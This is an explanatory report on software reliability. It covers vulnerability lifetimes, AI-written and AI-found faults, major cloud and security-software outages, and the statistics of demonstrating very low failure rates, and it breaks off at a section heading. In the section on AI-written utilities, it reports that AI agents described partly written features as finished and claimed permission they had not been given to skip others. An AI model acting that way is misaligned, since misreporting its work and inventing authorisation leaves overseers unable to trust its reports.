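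One can also use the pattern to calculate how the number of unrepaired vulnerabilities changes. If programmers add r vulnerabilities a year and each lasts τ years on average, the number settles at r × τ. A project that adds 100 a year, each lasting four years on average, will carry about 400, even though it keeps repairing them. If it stops adding new ones, the 400 fall to about 147 after four years and 54 after eight.

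Around 2019, Google's Android team began writing more of its new code in memory-safe languages, which rule out one class of faults, and left most of the old code in place. Google (2024) reported that memory-safety flaws fell from 76 percent of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24 percent in 2024. Vander Stoep (2025) reported in *Rust in Android* that the share had fallen below 20 percent for the first time.

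The share of memory-safety flaws can fall simply because other kinds become more common, so the absolute numbers matter too. Android had 223 memory-safety flaws in 2019 and 85 in 2022, according to the security company ThreatDown, and Google projected 36 for the whole of 2024. Combined with the percentages, these counts imply that Android's total reported vulnerabilities fell from roughly 290 in 2019 to 150 in 2024, while those unrelated to memory rose from about 70 to 110. The improvement is therefore large, but mostly confined to the kind of flaw Google set out to prevent.

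Vander Stoep also compares the density of memory-safety flaws in Android's old and new code. The C and C++ code has had about 1,000 per million lines. In about 5 million lines of Rust, a memory-safe language, the team has found one, which it corrected before release. The thousandfold difference depends on that single flaw, and people have had less time to examine the Rust code, but neither is likely to account for most of the difference. Preventing memory-safety flaws doesn't prevent other kinds of fault. When Miller and colleagues tested 14 Unix utilities that volunteers had rewritten in Rust, three hung, compared with one of the standard versions. At least two of the three hung because they used a method that became extremely slow on long inputs.

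### Aircraft and data centres

Certified aircraft software has the best reliability record. Regulators require more reviews, tests and documents for programs whose failure would have worse effects. Airliners have used computerised flight controls since the 1980s and, as far as is publicly known, investigators have never blamed a fatal airliner crash on certified flight software that did not meet its specification. The Qantas flaw of 2008 is one of the worst cases, and the aircraft landed safely.

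Whether the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes count as software failures depends on whether software must have "departed from its specification" to fail. Boeing had added a program called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS relied on one at a time. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, false sensor readings caused MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

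MCAS did what Boeing had specified. Boeing had assumed that if the program acted wrongly, pilots would recognise the problem and counter it within seconds. Avižienis and colleagues would call this a specification fault. Neither a count of coding errors nor a record of how often certified software fails to meet its requirements would include it. The accidents show that such a record is a poor guide to safety when the requirements are wrong. They are also evidence against the aviation process as a whole, because certification includes reviewing the requirements and the assumptions behind them.

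In November 2025, after the JetBlue incident near Tampa, Airbus recalled about 6,000 A320-family aircraft, telling airlines to change their software or hardware before flying them again. On most of them, engineers could restore the previous software version in a few hours. The newer certified version was apparently less robust than the one it replaced, which is the effect of new releases that Hoare described, and this counts against the favourable record. However, one incident without a death led to a repair of the whole fleet within days. Few other industries react so quickly to a single failure, and an airliner can stay on the ground until it is repaired.

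Good counts of failures are rare outside aviation, as the US National Research Council complained in 2007. The best-known figures for data centres come from surveys by the Uptime Institute, which advises their operators. The share of operators who said they had had an outage in the previous three years fell from 78 percent in 2020 to 53 percent in 2024. This is encouraging, but operators choose whether to answer, those with poor records have a reason not to, and the respondents may differ from year to year. Power problems also cause more of the serious outages than software does. And because the survey counts operators, a small company's brief outage carries the same weight as a failure at a cloud provider on which thousands of other companies depend.

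### Code written by AI

AI now writes a large amount of new software, so the quality of its code will increasingly determine whether software becomes more reliable. *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (Shafique, Miller and Heymann, 2026) summarises several early results, which were poor. In 2022 Pearce and colleagues found vulnerabilities in about 40 percent of the code one assistant suggested. Perry and colleagues found that programmers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one, but were more likely to believe it was secure. In 2025 Shukla and colleagues had a model rewrite short programs repeatedly, and security tended to get worse with each round, even when they asked for improvements. In a 2026 project where AI agents added features to existing programs, the best agent's changes were both correct and secure only 23.8 percent of the time.

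Shafique and colleagues tested a more careful process, in which AI agents, running mainly on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, wrote new versions of ten Linux utilities from the user manuals. Separate agents listed the required features, designed the program, wrote it, checked it against the manual and looked for security faults. A person settled questions that the manual left open. The agents could not read or run the existing programs, although the model may have seen some of that code in training. The researchers then fuzz-tested the existing and new versions with the group's classic method and with AFL++, a modern tool that tracks which parts of a program each input reaches and alters the most promising inputs.

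The human-written versions had 19 distinct failures and the AI-written versions had five. Three of those five came from standard libraries that the human versions also used. A fourth, in a calculator program, occurred in both versions because a few typed letters can stand for a calculation so large that it practically never ends. Only the fifth, an indexing program that became extremely slow on long lines, was specific to the AI-written code. The AI versions had three hangs and the human versions had four, so the researchers' statement that AI-written code was more likely to hang is true only of hangs as a share of failures.

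This is a remarkable result for a first release, because the human versions had been in use for decades. However, the test recorded only crashes and hangs, and a program can avoid both by doing less. One human-written command interpreter crashed on a strange nested expression, and the AI version avoided the crash by rejecting all such expressions. The AI's file-transfer program avoided another crash in a way that also made it silently discard accented letters and other non-English characters.

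The first drafts did much worse in ordinary use. The clearest case was make, a tool that assembles large programs from their parts. The AI's version passed all the tests the agents had written for it and went through more than 20 rounds of checking, but at first it could build little beyond a simple program. The researchers found this out by trying to build the Linux kernel and 17 other real packages, and the repairs took about another week. In a text viewer, 11 options did nothing, although 1,217 of 1,221 tests passed. The agents also reported partly written features as finished, and claimed permission to skip others when nobody had given it.

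The AI's code was robust before it was reliable, whereas human-written utilities have usually become reliable first. The agents that wrote the tests used the same manual as the agents that wrote the program, and they overlooked the same things. Independent use exposed the missing features, much as Parnas would have expected. The study covers ten small, well-documented programs with long-established behaviour, so it is only weak evidence about new systems with unclear requirements.

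### AI as a finder of faults

In October 2026, two flaws in the programming language PHP, together known as PHP2Shell, showed that AI can help find ways to attack old code. The flaws could let an outsider run programs on a website's server without logging in. According to the BBC, cited in *PHP2Shell alarm a major cyber security wake-up call* (Tredger, 2026), researchers had worried about a theoretical weakness in PHP in 2024 but could not work out how anyone would attack it. With the help of OpenAI's models, researchers then found a way. *5 Things To Know About ‘Critical’ PHP Vulnerabilities Exploitation* (Alspach, 2026) gives the flaws' severity as 9.2 out of 10 and quotes an estimate by Wiz, a security company owned by Google, that 70 percent of the internet was affected.

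PHP's maintainers had planned to announce the flaws and the fixes together, but details leaked, and they released emergency fixes on 21 October. Constantin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell* that, according to OpenAI, AI had found the problem before attackers did. But several security companies saw attempts to exploit the flaws before the fixes came out, according to Arghire (2026) in *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors*. The Dutch national cybersecurity centre took its own website offline as a precaution.

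Cross (2026) reports in *PHP Patches Fix Critical PHP2Shell RCE Vulnerabilities* that Wiz's researchers described the bug as a decade old. That is not unusual for PHP, whose vulnerabilities Alexopoulos and colleagues found to be nearly eight years old on average. People had suspected a fault for at least two years, but nobody had turned the suspicion into a working attack, and a fault with no known trigger is easy to leave alone. Hoare's advice to leave the rarest errors in place made sense when only chance could trigger them, but it makes less sense when anyone with a capable AI model can search for the trigger.

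### A shrinking stock or a better view of it

A run of discoveries like this could mean that programmers are finally clearing out old faults, or that there were always far more faults than anyone had counted. Linux developers debated the same question long before AI. In 2010 a prominent Linux developer suggested that most newly announced security holes were very old ones found by new tools, and that the project was therefore fixing security problems faster than it created them.

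Alexopoulos and colleagues tested this idea. The average age of the vulnerabilities that projects repaired had been rising by about 43 days a year, as the optimistic view predicts. But if fewer new vulnerabilities were coming in, young ones should also have become scarce, changing the shape of the age distribution, and it stayed exponential. The researchers concluded that projects were more likely adding vulnerabilities at least as fast as they removed them, while the code as a whole grew older. In some projects, however, including Chromium, the gap between the age of vulnerable code and the age of all code was widening, which may mean that the oldest parts are becoming sound.

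They also found that the average age of faults discovered in Linux neither jumped nor then dropped after modern fuzzing tools came into wide use around 2016. Both should have happened if the tools were exhausting the stock of faults, because they would have found old faults first and then begun to catch new ones early.

Another way to judge how many faults remain is to compare two independent searches. If they keep finding the same faults, few are probably left. Shafique and colleagues ran two kinds of fuzz test, the classic method and AFL++, on the same programs. Excluding the text viewer, which AFL++ could not test, the classic method found eight failures and AFL++ found 17, with only four in common. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population from two rounds of trapping by multiplying the two catches and dividing by the overlap. The same calculation gives 34 failures (8 × 17 ÷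 4), compared with the 21 that the two methods found between them. The estimate is rough, because the methods search differently and neither detects faults that cause no crash or hang. But they had no crashes in common, so there are probably more faults to find even in small programs that researchers have tested for decades.

The AI agents' own searches also kept finding more faults. In the text viewer, the agents fixed a fault that left files open in one round of checking, found three more of the same kind in the next, and found another in a later round. Similarly, five days after PHP's emergency corrections, *Experts reveal another major PHP2Shell bug* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported a further flaw that could let attackers run their own code.

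So far, finding vulnerabilities has mostly revealed how many there are. Android's memory-safety flaws are the clearest exception, and they declined mainly because Google introduced fewer new ones. AI could raise or lower the number of vulnerabilities. If it cuts their average life from four years to two, but programmers use it to write twice as much code with the same density of vulnerabilities, the project that had 400 will still have 400. If AI-written code also has a lower density of vulnerabilities, as the utilities experiment suggests it can, the number will fall. The ages of repaired vulnerabilities should show which is happening. In either case, people would first find decade-old vulnerabilities such as the one in PHP, but old vulnerabilities would then stay hard to find for several years, even with better tools, only if the total were shrinking.

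## How operating systems and networks fail under rare conditions

Fault counts usually cover one program at a time, but programs depend on other systems. The software that steers a driverless taxi gets memory and processor time from an operating system, reads sensors through code written by other companies, and may exchange messages over a network. Any of these can fail even when the steering program is correct.

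Peter Neumann, a computer scientist at SRI International, has made this argument for decades. He runs the Risks Forum, an online collection of computer failures whose first issue, in August 1985, covered Parnas's resignation. In *Reflections on System Trustworthiness*, Neumann (2007) argues that systems are at risk unless the computing resources they rely on are trustworthy. He adds that applications such as power grids and air traffic control need more trustworthy systems than anyone had or was likely to have soon.

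One half of the argument is about dependence. If an application stops whenever any layer beneath it stops, the failure rates add up:

λ(total) = λ(application) + λ(operating system) + λ(hardware) + λ(network)

Suppose the steering program fails once in 10 million hours, the threshold for ultra-reliability, but the operating system crashes once in 10,000 hours. One or the other then fails about once in 9,990 hours. Even a perfect steering program would only reduce that to once in 10,000 hours.

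Safety and timeliness are properties of the whole system. If three programs pass a braking command along a chain, and each takes up to its own limit of 50 milliseconds, the command can take 150 milliseconds to arrive. That is too late if the brakes need it within 100. Neumann therefore argues in *Computer-Related Risk Futures* that engineers should evaluate whole systems, ideally by combining subsystems whose joint behaviour they can predict.

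Engineers can build a dependable service from undependable parts, so the claim about dependence is too strong if taken literally. Internet links routinely lose data, so the sending computer numbers each packet and resends the missing ones. Memory chips can store extra bits to correct a flipped one. But these methods work only for failures that somebody anticipated, and resending a packet takes time. An application can be more trustworthy than the layer beneath it only if it can detect that layer's failures and correct them in time.

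Neumann's evidence is also one-sided, as he recognises, because people rarely send success stories to the Risks Forum. A collection of failures can show what goes wrong, but not how often. To find that out, researchers have had to test the systems directly or sample their failures systematically.

### Giving operating systems bad values

Programs ask the operating system for services such as opening a file or setting a timer, and each request carries values, such as the name of the file. In the 1990s a group at Carnegie Mellon University began to test what happens when the values make no sense. Koopman, Sung and colleagues, in *Comparing Operating Systems Using Robustness Benchmarks*, tested five operating systems and graded the results on a five-point scale that spells CRASH:

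- Catastrophic: the whole computer crashes.
- Restart: the program hangs until someone stops it.
- Abort: the program ends abnormally.
- Silent: the operating system gives no sign that anything is wrong.
- Hindering: it reports the wrong error.

The group then automated the method in a tool called Ballista. For each type of value, Ballista has a small stock of ordinary and exceptional examples. For a file, these might include an open one, a closed one and a deleted one. Ballista combines these examples, so a request that takes three values, with ten examples of each, produces 1,000 tests. In *The Exception Handling Effectiveness of POSIX Operating Systems*, Koopman and DeVale (2000) used the tool to test up to 233 requests on each of 15 operating systems that followed POSIX, a standard list of such requests.

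Depending on the system, only 55 to 76 percent of the exceptional tests produced an error code, the response that lets a program handle the problem. Between 18 and 33 percent ended the request abnormally, and 6 to 19 percent gave no indication of error. On five of the systems, a single request with bad values could crash the whole computer.

The silent cases are the most worrying for an autonomous system, because the program carries on as if it had saved the data or set the timer. However, many developers thought the caller should check the values it passes, and the standard often left the response to bad ones undefined. The percentages also depend on which values the researchers chose, and they don't measure how often programs pass such values. The systems tested are now more than 25 years old.

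### Errors that the software noticed

In a large online service, hundreds of computers share the work and some part is always failing, so the software contains a lot of code for handling errors. *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (Yuan et al., 2014) studied how well this works, using a random sample of 198 failures that users had reported in five widely used systems for storing and processing data across many machines. In 48 of them, which the researchers called catastrophic, all or most users lost the service or their data.

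In 92 percent of the catastrophic failures, the software detected a minor error but handled it incorrectly. In 35 percent of the catastrophic failures, the mistake was trivial: the error-handling code was empty, only recorded the error, shut down far more than it needed to, or contained little except a programmer's note to finish it later. In another 23 percent, the mistake was specific to the system, but any test that ran the error-handling code would have exposed it.

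This supports the first two premises of the case against conventional development, since the faults were latent and an uncommon event triggered them. But it also suggests that ordinary methods could do much better. Testers could reproduce almost all of the 198 failures on three machines or fewer, without a full data centre. The researchers wrote a simple program that searches for the trivial mistakes, and developers of nine systems confirmed or fixed 143 bugs and bad practices that it found. Hoare's account would predict that such mistakes survive, because error-handling code rarely runs.

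Networks add errors that are harder to recognise. In a network partition, every computer is running but some can't reach others. Suppose three computers hold copies of a customer's records and one of them, the leader, accepts all changes. If the leader loses contact with the other two, they may treat it as crashed and replace it. Both leaders then accept changes. When the connection returns, the system has to reconcile two sets of changes and may discard one.

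*An Analysis of Network-Partitioning Failures in Cloud Systems* (Alquraan et al., 2018) examines 136 failures in 25 systems that occurred when network faults cut some machines off from others. About 80 percent had catastrophic effects, such as lost data, deleted data that reappeared, or two programs that were each given exclusive use of the same resource. In 21 percent, the damage persisted after the network recovered. Isolating one machine was enough to cause 88 percent of the failures. Many resulted from design flaws, so they could have occurred even if programmers had implemented the design perfectly. The researchers then built a tool that deliberately cuts connections, tested seven popular systems with it, and found 32 more failures.

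Both studies started from reported failures, so they show what causes failures but not how often failures happen. Neither counts the network partitions that systems handled correctly.

A partial loss of network connection can do more harm than a complete one. On 5 October 2026, according to the outage-tracking site Network Incidents, a fault at a cloud provider disrupted some database connections from one of the regions used by GitHub, a service for software developers. Requests to an unreachable database would have failed at once if the connection had been refused, but instead they waited to time out, piled up and used all the memory of the program that assigned jobs. The jobs moved to a healthy region, which then became overloaded too. For about 90 minutes, most jobs did not start within five minutes.

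### Overload that outlasts its cause

Some systems stay down even after the problem that brought them down is gone. *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson et al., 2021) named this a metastable failure.

Suppose a service can answer 1,000 requests a second and its users send 800. Then a brief stall leaves requests unanswered, so each user's software sends every request three times. The service now receives 2,400 requests a second but can process only 1,000, so the queue grows by 1,400 every second. After five seconds, 7,000 requests are waiting, and a new one will wait seven seconds for its answer.

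If users' software gives up after two seconds, the service is now processing requests that nobody is waiting for, so it is fully busy but does almost no useful work. New requests also time out, so they too arrive three times. These repeats are enough to keep the service down, even long after the stall has ended.

The service can therefore be either healthy or jammed with the same 800 users. Once jammed, it will recover without help only if real demand falls below 333 requests a second, because repeats triple the load and the service can handle only 1,000. Otherwise somebody must turn users away, stop the repeats or add enough capacity for all 2,400 requests. When demand is between 333 and 1,000, the service can run well for years until something disturbs it. Operators usually want to be in that range, because running at a third of capacity means paying for idle machines.

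The system would pass a test at 800 requests a second, and it would pass a test of a brief stall at a quiet time. A test would reveal the problem only if the stall came at a busy time and the simulated users retried their requests as real users do. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang et al., 2022) found 22 such failures in the public reports of 11 organisations. At least four of Amazon's 15 major cloud outages over a decade were of this type.

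### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

CrowdStrike sells security software that watches for attacks from inside the Windows kernel, where it can see everything other programs do. Kernel code is not isolated from the rest of the system, so if it makes a serious memory error, Windows stops the whole computer rather than risk corrupting data.

According to CrowdStrike's analysis, the latent fault dated from February 2024, when the company released a new type of detection rule. The rule type's definition listed 21 pieces of information to check, but the program supplied only 20. This caused no failure at first, because the rules that CrowdStrike sent out in March and April accepted any value for the twenty-first, so the program never looked at it. The company's tests also accepted any value for it, so they did not expose the fault.

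On 19 July CrowdStrike sent out a rule that did need the twenty-first value. The program that checked the rule was also written as if there were 21 values, so the rule passed. On customers' computers, the security software read past the end of its list, used whatever was there as an address, and crashed Windows. CrowdStrike withdrew the rule after 78 minutes. By then, Microsoft estimated, the rule had reached about 8.5 million computers, less than one percent of those running Windows, including machines at airlines, hospitals and banks.

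Restarting usually did not help, because the security software loaded the same rule early in the start-up and crashed again. At many organisations, staff had to go to each computer and delete the file containing the rule by hand. It took about ten days for 99 percent of the machines to come back online.

The airlines' check-in programs did not cause this failure, which illustrates Neumann's point about dependence. But such harm may be avoidable. CrowdStrike released new versions of its program in stages but sent new rules to all its customers at once. If it had tried the rule on a few thousand machines first, it would have found the fault within minutes. It afterwards began releasing its rules in stages too.

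### The Amazon outage of October 2025

In the Amazon outage, one copy of the address-keeping programs ran unusually slowly, which triggered a latent fault in those programs. Engineers restored the database's missing addresses by 2:25 a.m. Pacific time, but the outage lasted until the afternoon.

According to Amazon's report on the outage, a separate program manages the physical machines on which customers rent virtual computers. The program must keep renewing a lease on each machine, and renewal required the database. While the database was unreachable, leases ran out, and machines without a lease could not accept new virtual computers.

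When the database returned, the manager tried to renew the leases on its whole fleet. There were so many that renewals timed out before it could complete them, and it queued them to try again. This is the same loop as in the 800-user example, with machines in place of users. At 4:14, nearly two hours after the original cause was gone, engineers limited the incoming work and began restarting parts of the manager. It had all its leases back by 5:28.

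The recovery then caused a third problem. Customers' new virtual computers started faster than Amazon's network could send them their settings. Automatic health checks removed some of these computers from service because they did not respond. They often responded to the next check, so the system put them back. These repeated removals took away working capacity, and at 9:36 the engineers turned off automatic removal.

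Each program did roughly what its designers intended. Removing a computer that didn't respond was correct if it had broken down, but the health checks made no provision for a computer that was merely waiting for its settings. This is an example of Neumann's second point, about properties of the whole, and testing each program separately would probably not have revealed the problem.

### The Microsoft outage of November 2026

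On 12 November 2026 millions of people lost access to Microsoft's email service, Exchange Online, and to many connected products. The disruption lasted from 16:20 UTC that day to 16:10 the next, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026), a summary of Microsoft's final report.

Microsoft introduced the latent fault in July, in a change meant to fix an earlier problem on the gateway servers, which pass users' traffic to the email system. According to the preliminary report quoted in Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* (2026), Microsoft rolled out the change over several weeks and saw nothing wrong for more than three months. Under certain loads, though, the change caused lock contention. A lock allows only one task at a time to use a piece of shared data, so when too many tasks need the same lock, they wait and work piles up.

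Microsoft had tested the change under load, but on older and weaker machines and with simulated traffic that differed from what the servers later received. The Straits Times' *Microsoft bug undetected since July triggered worldwide outage* (2026) explains that the bug did more damage on newer hardware with more processing power. This made the weaker machines an easier test, although they would normally be expected to fail first. Parnas had warned that success at one point is little evidence of success at the next.

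Three conditions combined to trigger the outage. About 15 hours before the main outage, a problem with Teams, Microsoft's messaging service, caused its traffic to switch automatically to the gateways that served email. Nearly 14 percent of the gateways' capacity was out of service, so each remaining server had about 16 percent more load (1 ÷ 0.86). Then the North American working day reached its peak. The preliminary report attributed the missing capacity to an unrelated issue, but the final report from Microsoft (2026) attributes it to planned maintenance. It adds that the three conditions together were within normal operating limits and would have caused no disruption without the defect.

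During Microsoft's Exchange outage, the system was supposed to contain the failure by sending traffic from unresponsive servers to healthy ones, but this pushed the healthy servers into the same fault. The regions were also supposed to be isolated from each other, but a separate problem broke that isolation. CircleID's *How Microsoft's Exchange Outage Cascaded Across the Globe* reports traffic data in which half of the 32 worst-affected locations had lost more than half their traffic within 14 minutes of the visible collapse. At the worst point, more than 80 percent of the gateway servers were unresponsive.

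Users' devices kept trying to connect. CircleID reports that attempts rose to as much as 68 percent above the expected level, while connections that received a reply fell to about 27 percent of the expected level. If a fifth of the servers had to handle all those attempts, each would have received about eight times its usual number (1.68 ÷ 0.2). Servers that the engineers restarted soon failed again. Undoing recent updates, the usual first remedy, had no effect because the harmful update was months old. According to The Straits Times, Microsoft took about 15 hours to start deploying a fix. Infoblox's *Anatomy of a Cascading Failure* (2026) dates the return to normal service to about 11:20 UTC on 13 November, earlier than the end time Microsoft gave.

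CircleID calls the outage metastable, and the waiting traffic did prolong it. The outage wasn't purely metastable, though, because every server that came back still had the defect. Blocking the repeated attempts would have helped, but the servers would have remained vulnerable at the next busy hour.

### A flaw that sat in Linux for 11 years

In November 2026 the researcher Hyunwoo Kim disclosed a flaw in Linux, nicknamed NoisyTCP, that lets an outsider crash a server by sending it specially constructed traffic. *CVE-2026-99288 NoisyTCP* (Bailey, 2026) reports that the flaw had been in the kernel since October 2015.

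When data arrives, the kernel must find the connection it belongs to. To save time, it searches its records without locking them. While one processor core is searching, another may reuse a closed connection's memory for a new one. If the search reaches the new record before it is complete, the kernel can try to follow an address that hasn't been filled in yet, and the whole machine stops.

The server crashes only if two things happen at almost the same instant while it is spreading incoming traffic over several cores. In Kim's tests, virtual machines with standard web or remote-login software crashed within five seconds to two minutes. A quiet physical server lasted about 14 hours, 400 to 10,000 times as long. Although the software was essentially the same, a tester who ran only the physical server for a working day would not have seen a crash.

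Eleven years is a long time for a flaw to survive, but not extraordinary. If vulnerabilities disappear at the average rate that Alexopoulos and colleagues measured, about one in 15 would last that long. The flaw is also the kind of timing fault for which Hoare recommended proof. Bailey found no reports of attacks, and apparently nobody had connected an accidental crash with the flaw before it was disclosed, so Linux was reliable for ordinary users in spite of it. After the disclosure, anyone could download a program that triggers the flaw, which immediately made the same code less trustworthy. Administrators could install a corrected kernel, but they had to restart each machine to use it.

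### What a good average means for a controller

These stories arguably give a distorted picture. Linux and Windows run for months without a crash on most machines, and cloud services have very little downtime overall. A Microsoft customer who lost email for the whole day, but had no other outage that year, still had a service that worked 99.7 percent of the time. The automatic transfer that spread the November failure has presumably also hidden many broken servers from users, and news reports don't cover those cases. The damage was also mostly temporary, and Microsoft's customers used telephones and paper until their email came back.

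For most purposes this is a convincing defence of ordinary software. It is weaker for a machine that controls something moving, because an average does not show how long each interruption lasts. A computer that works 99.999 percent of the time is out of action for about 315 seconds a year. Spread over 315,000 pauses of a thousandth of a second, that downtime might not affect a car's braking system. But during a single five-minute pause, a car moving at 100 kilometres an hour would travel 28 metres without steering in the first second.

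The recoveries also depended on people, who needed minutes or hours to understand what was happening. In three of the four cases, the usual remedies were unreliable: restarting didn't work for many of CrowdStrike's customers, undoing recent updates didn't help Microsoft's engineers, and Amazon's engineers had to turn off an automatic safeguard. A controller that has to act within a tenth of a second can't wait for people to diagnose a failure and find a remedy that works.

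Designers of cars and aircraft allow for network failures by putting the controls on board, often on a small operating system with fixed time limits, so that losing the network may cut off information or remote help but does not disable the brakes. This protects well against failures like the Amazon and Microsoft cases, since a fault in a distant data centre cannot stop a computer that does not depend on it. It does less to prevent a failure like CrowdStrike's, in which a routine update crashed the machine itself, or one like NoisyTCP, in which the fault was in the kernel. Neumann concludes that life-critical systems need higher standards than conventional software.

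An on-board controller also needs a rule, chosen in advance, for what to do when a layer beneath it stops responding. Stopping the vehicle may be safe in a car park but dangerous in the fast lane of a motorway. Yuan and colleagues found that programmers often neglected this sort of error-handling code. If the controller's own operating system stops responding, a separate device that does not depend on that system must apply the rule.

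## Why testing and backup versions cannot establish very low failure rates

Before approving a flight computer or a braking controller, a regulator needs evidence that it will rarely fail. A long test without a failure can provide this evidence, but the test would be impractically long for the lowest failure rates. Engineers have tried to shorten the test by extrapolating from the faults they repair and by adding expert judgement. They have also tried running several versions of a program side by side, so that if one fails, another can compensate.

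### How long a failure-free test must last

If a system fails at a constant average rate of r per hour, the probability that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−rT). Suppose a tester wants to be able to say, with confidence C, that the true rate is below r. The test must be so long that a system with rate r would survive it with a probability of only 1 − C:

e^(−rT) = 1 − C

Taking logarithms gives the length of the test:

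T = −ln(1 − C) / r

To demonstrate a given average interval between failures with 95 percent confidence, a test must last about three times that interval, because −ln(0.05) is about 3. For 99 percent confidence, it must last 4.6 times that interval.

In civil aviation, the usual target is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft meeting this target would still have about a one in ten chance of such a failure over 30 years, and that each aircraft has many critical systems. Showing with 95 percent confidence that software meets the target takes 3 billion hours of testing. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, reproduce a table from the international safety standard IEC 61508 that gives the same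 figure.

Even a large fleet accumulates hours too slowly to establish very low failure rates. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports recalls of 4,488 driverless cars, apparently Waymo's entire fleet. If each car drove 12 hours a day, an assumption made here for illustration, the fleet would accumulate about 19.7 million hours a year.

| Failure rate to demonstrate | Failure-free hours needed (95 percent confidence) | Time for 4,488 cars at 12 hours a day |
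|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 6 days |
| 1 in 10 million hours | 30 million | 18 months |
| 1 in a billion hours | 3 billion | 152 years |

The fleet could therefore reach the threshold of ultra-reliability in a year and a half, but not the aviation target. Passing the test is also harder than meeting the target. A system that averages one failure per billion hours has only a 5 percent chance of running for 3 billion hours without failing, and one that fails a tenth as often has a 74 percent chance.

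Human drivers set a much easier standard. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock started from the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. With miles in place of hours, the formula requires 275 million miles without a death. They calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years. At the same speed, 4,488 cars driving 12 hours a day would need less than seven months. If one person died during the test, the cars would have to cover about 435 million miles in total to support the same claim. A large fleet can therefore gather enough evidence to compare its death rate with that of human drivers, but only after carrying people for all those miles.

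### Extrapolating from repaired faults

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a stricter target of at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight, or about one failure in 10 billion hours. Testers running one copy of the system would wait, on average, 1.14 million years to see a single failure. With ten copies they would wait 114,000 years, and with 10,000 copies, 114 years. Testers can rarely afford more than ten copies of an expensive fault-tolerant system.

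Programmers also repair the faults they find, and each repair should lengthen the time until the next failure. A reliability-growth model fits a curve to this improvement and extends it to predict how reliable the program will become. Butler and Finelli tried this method on six programs from an earlier experiment by Nagel and Skrivan. In one program, the probability of failure on each input was 0.98 after the first repair, 0.0026 after the third and 0.00077 after the sixth. On the fitted curve, the probability falls to about a quarter of its previous value with each repair.

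If the program handles ten inputs a second, a ten-hour flight contains 360,000 inputs. To meet the target, the probability of failure on each one must be below 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵. The curve reaches that level after 23 repairs. But programmers have to see a fault before they can repair it, and the 23rd would cause a failure only once in about 107 trillion inputs, or about once in 340,000 years at ten inputs a second. For the other five programs, the wait for the last fault ranges from 45,000 to 680,000 years. These figures also rest on the generous assumption that a curve fitted to six points keeps its shape while the failure rate falls by a factor of more than 200 billion.

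Real projects may improve more slowly than this curve. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) gives figures from the debugging of a command and control system. After 40 failures in 6,380 seconds of running, the estimated average time to the next failure was 289 seconds. After 130 failures in 74,364 seconds, it was 1,054 seconds. The estimate had increased less than fourfold, while the total running time had increased nearly twelvefold.

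As in Hoare's account, the faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first. Those that remain take longer to find, and removing each one improves reliability less. Littlewood cites E. N. Adams's 1984 analysis of large IBM systems, where about a third of the faults would each cause a failure only once in 5,000 years.

The last repair may also have made the program worse, and we can't tell from earlier failures how much worse. Littlewood's cautious solution is to treat the repaired program as a new one and count only the hours since the repair. But this discards most of the evidence that makes a growth model attractive.

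### What a perfect record is worth

Littlewood and Strigini asked what someone should believe about a program that has never failed. They used Bayes's theorem, a rule for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, and began with an observer who knows nothing about the program's failure rate. If it has run for t₀ hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

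After 1,000 hours without failure, the program has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 and one chance in ten of lasting another 9,000. An observer who wants an even chance of a billion hours without failure must first see the program run for a billion hours without failing. Someone who already believed strongly in the program can conclude more, but mostly because of that belief. In Littlewood and Strigini's example, a tester who wants an even chance of a million hours without failure but can test for only 1,000 essentially has to believe in the million hours before testing starts.

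A company's past success is only limited evidence that its next system will meet a very demanding reliability target. Suppose the company has built n similar systems by the same method, and all of them met the target. With no other information, the probability that the next one will meet it is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes this is 11/12, which leaves about an 8 percent chance of falling short. The next system may also be less similar to the others than it looks.

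Engineers may still be able to build extremely reliable software. American telephone switches reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. But Littlewood and Strigini claim that nobody can know beforehand that a new system will do as well.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini said they had never proposed a fixed limit on how low a failure rate can be shown, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands, though later writers often credited them with one. (A demand is an occasion when a system has to act, such as an emergency that requires a reactor to shut down.) They called it absurd to apply the same limit to every system. A nuclear protection system might in principle need only a few lines of code and no operating system, whereas air traffic control involves many connected computers. They also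 noted that faster, cheaper machines had made very long simulated tests possible. With enough simulated hours, the main doubts are whether the simulation is faithful and whether the program that checks the answers is correct.

Testers can try every possible input to some small programs, which removes the need for statistics. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) describes a test system that ran a control algorithm already in service through 320 cases a second on each processor core. A program that takes three 8-bit numbers and three on-off signals has about 134 million possible inputs, which 32 cores could test in under four hours at that rate. Exhaustive testing works only if the program's output does not depend on earlier inputs. For software that runs continuously, Ashmore accepts that demonstrating a rate of one failure in a million hours at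 99 percent confidence would take 4.61 million hours, which he says stretches "the bounds of plausibility".

### Using expert judgement cautiously

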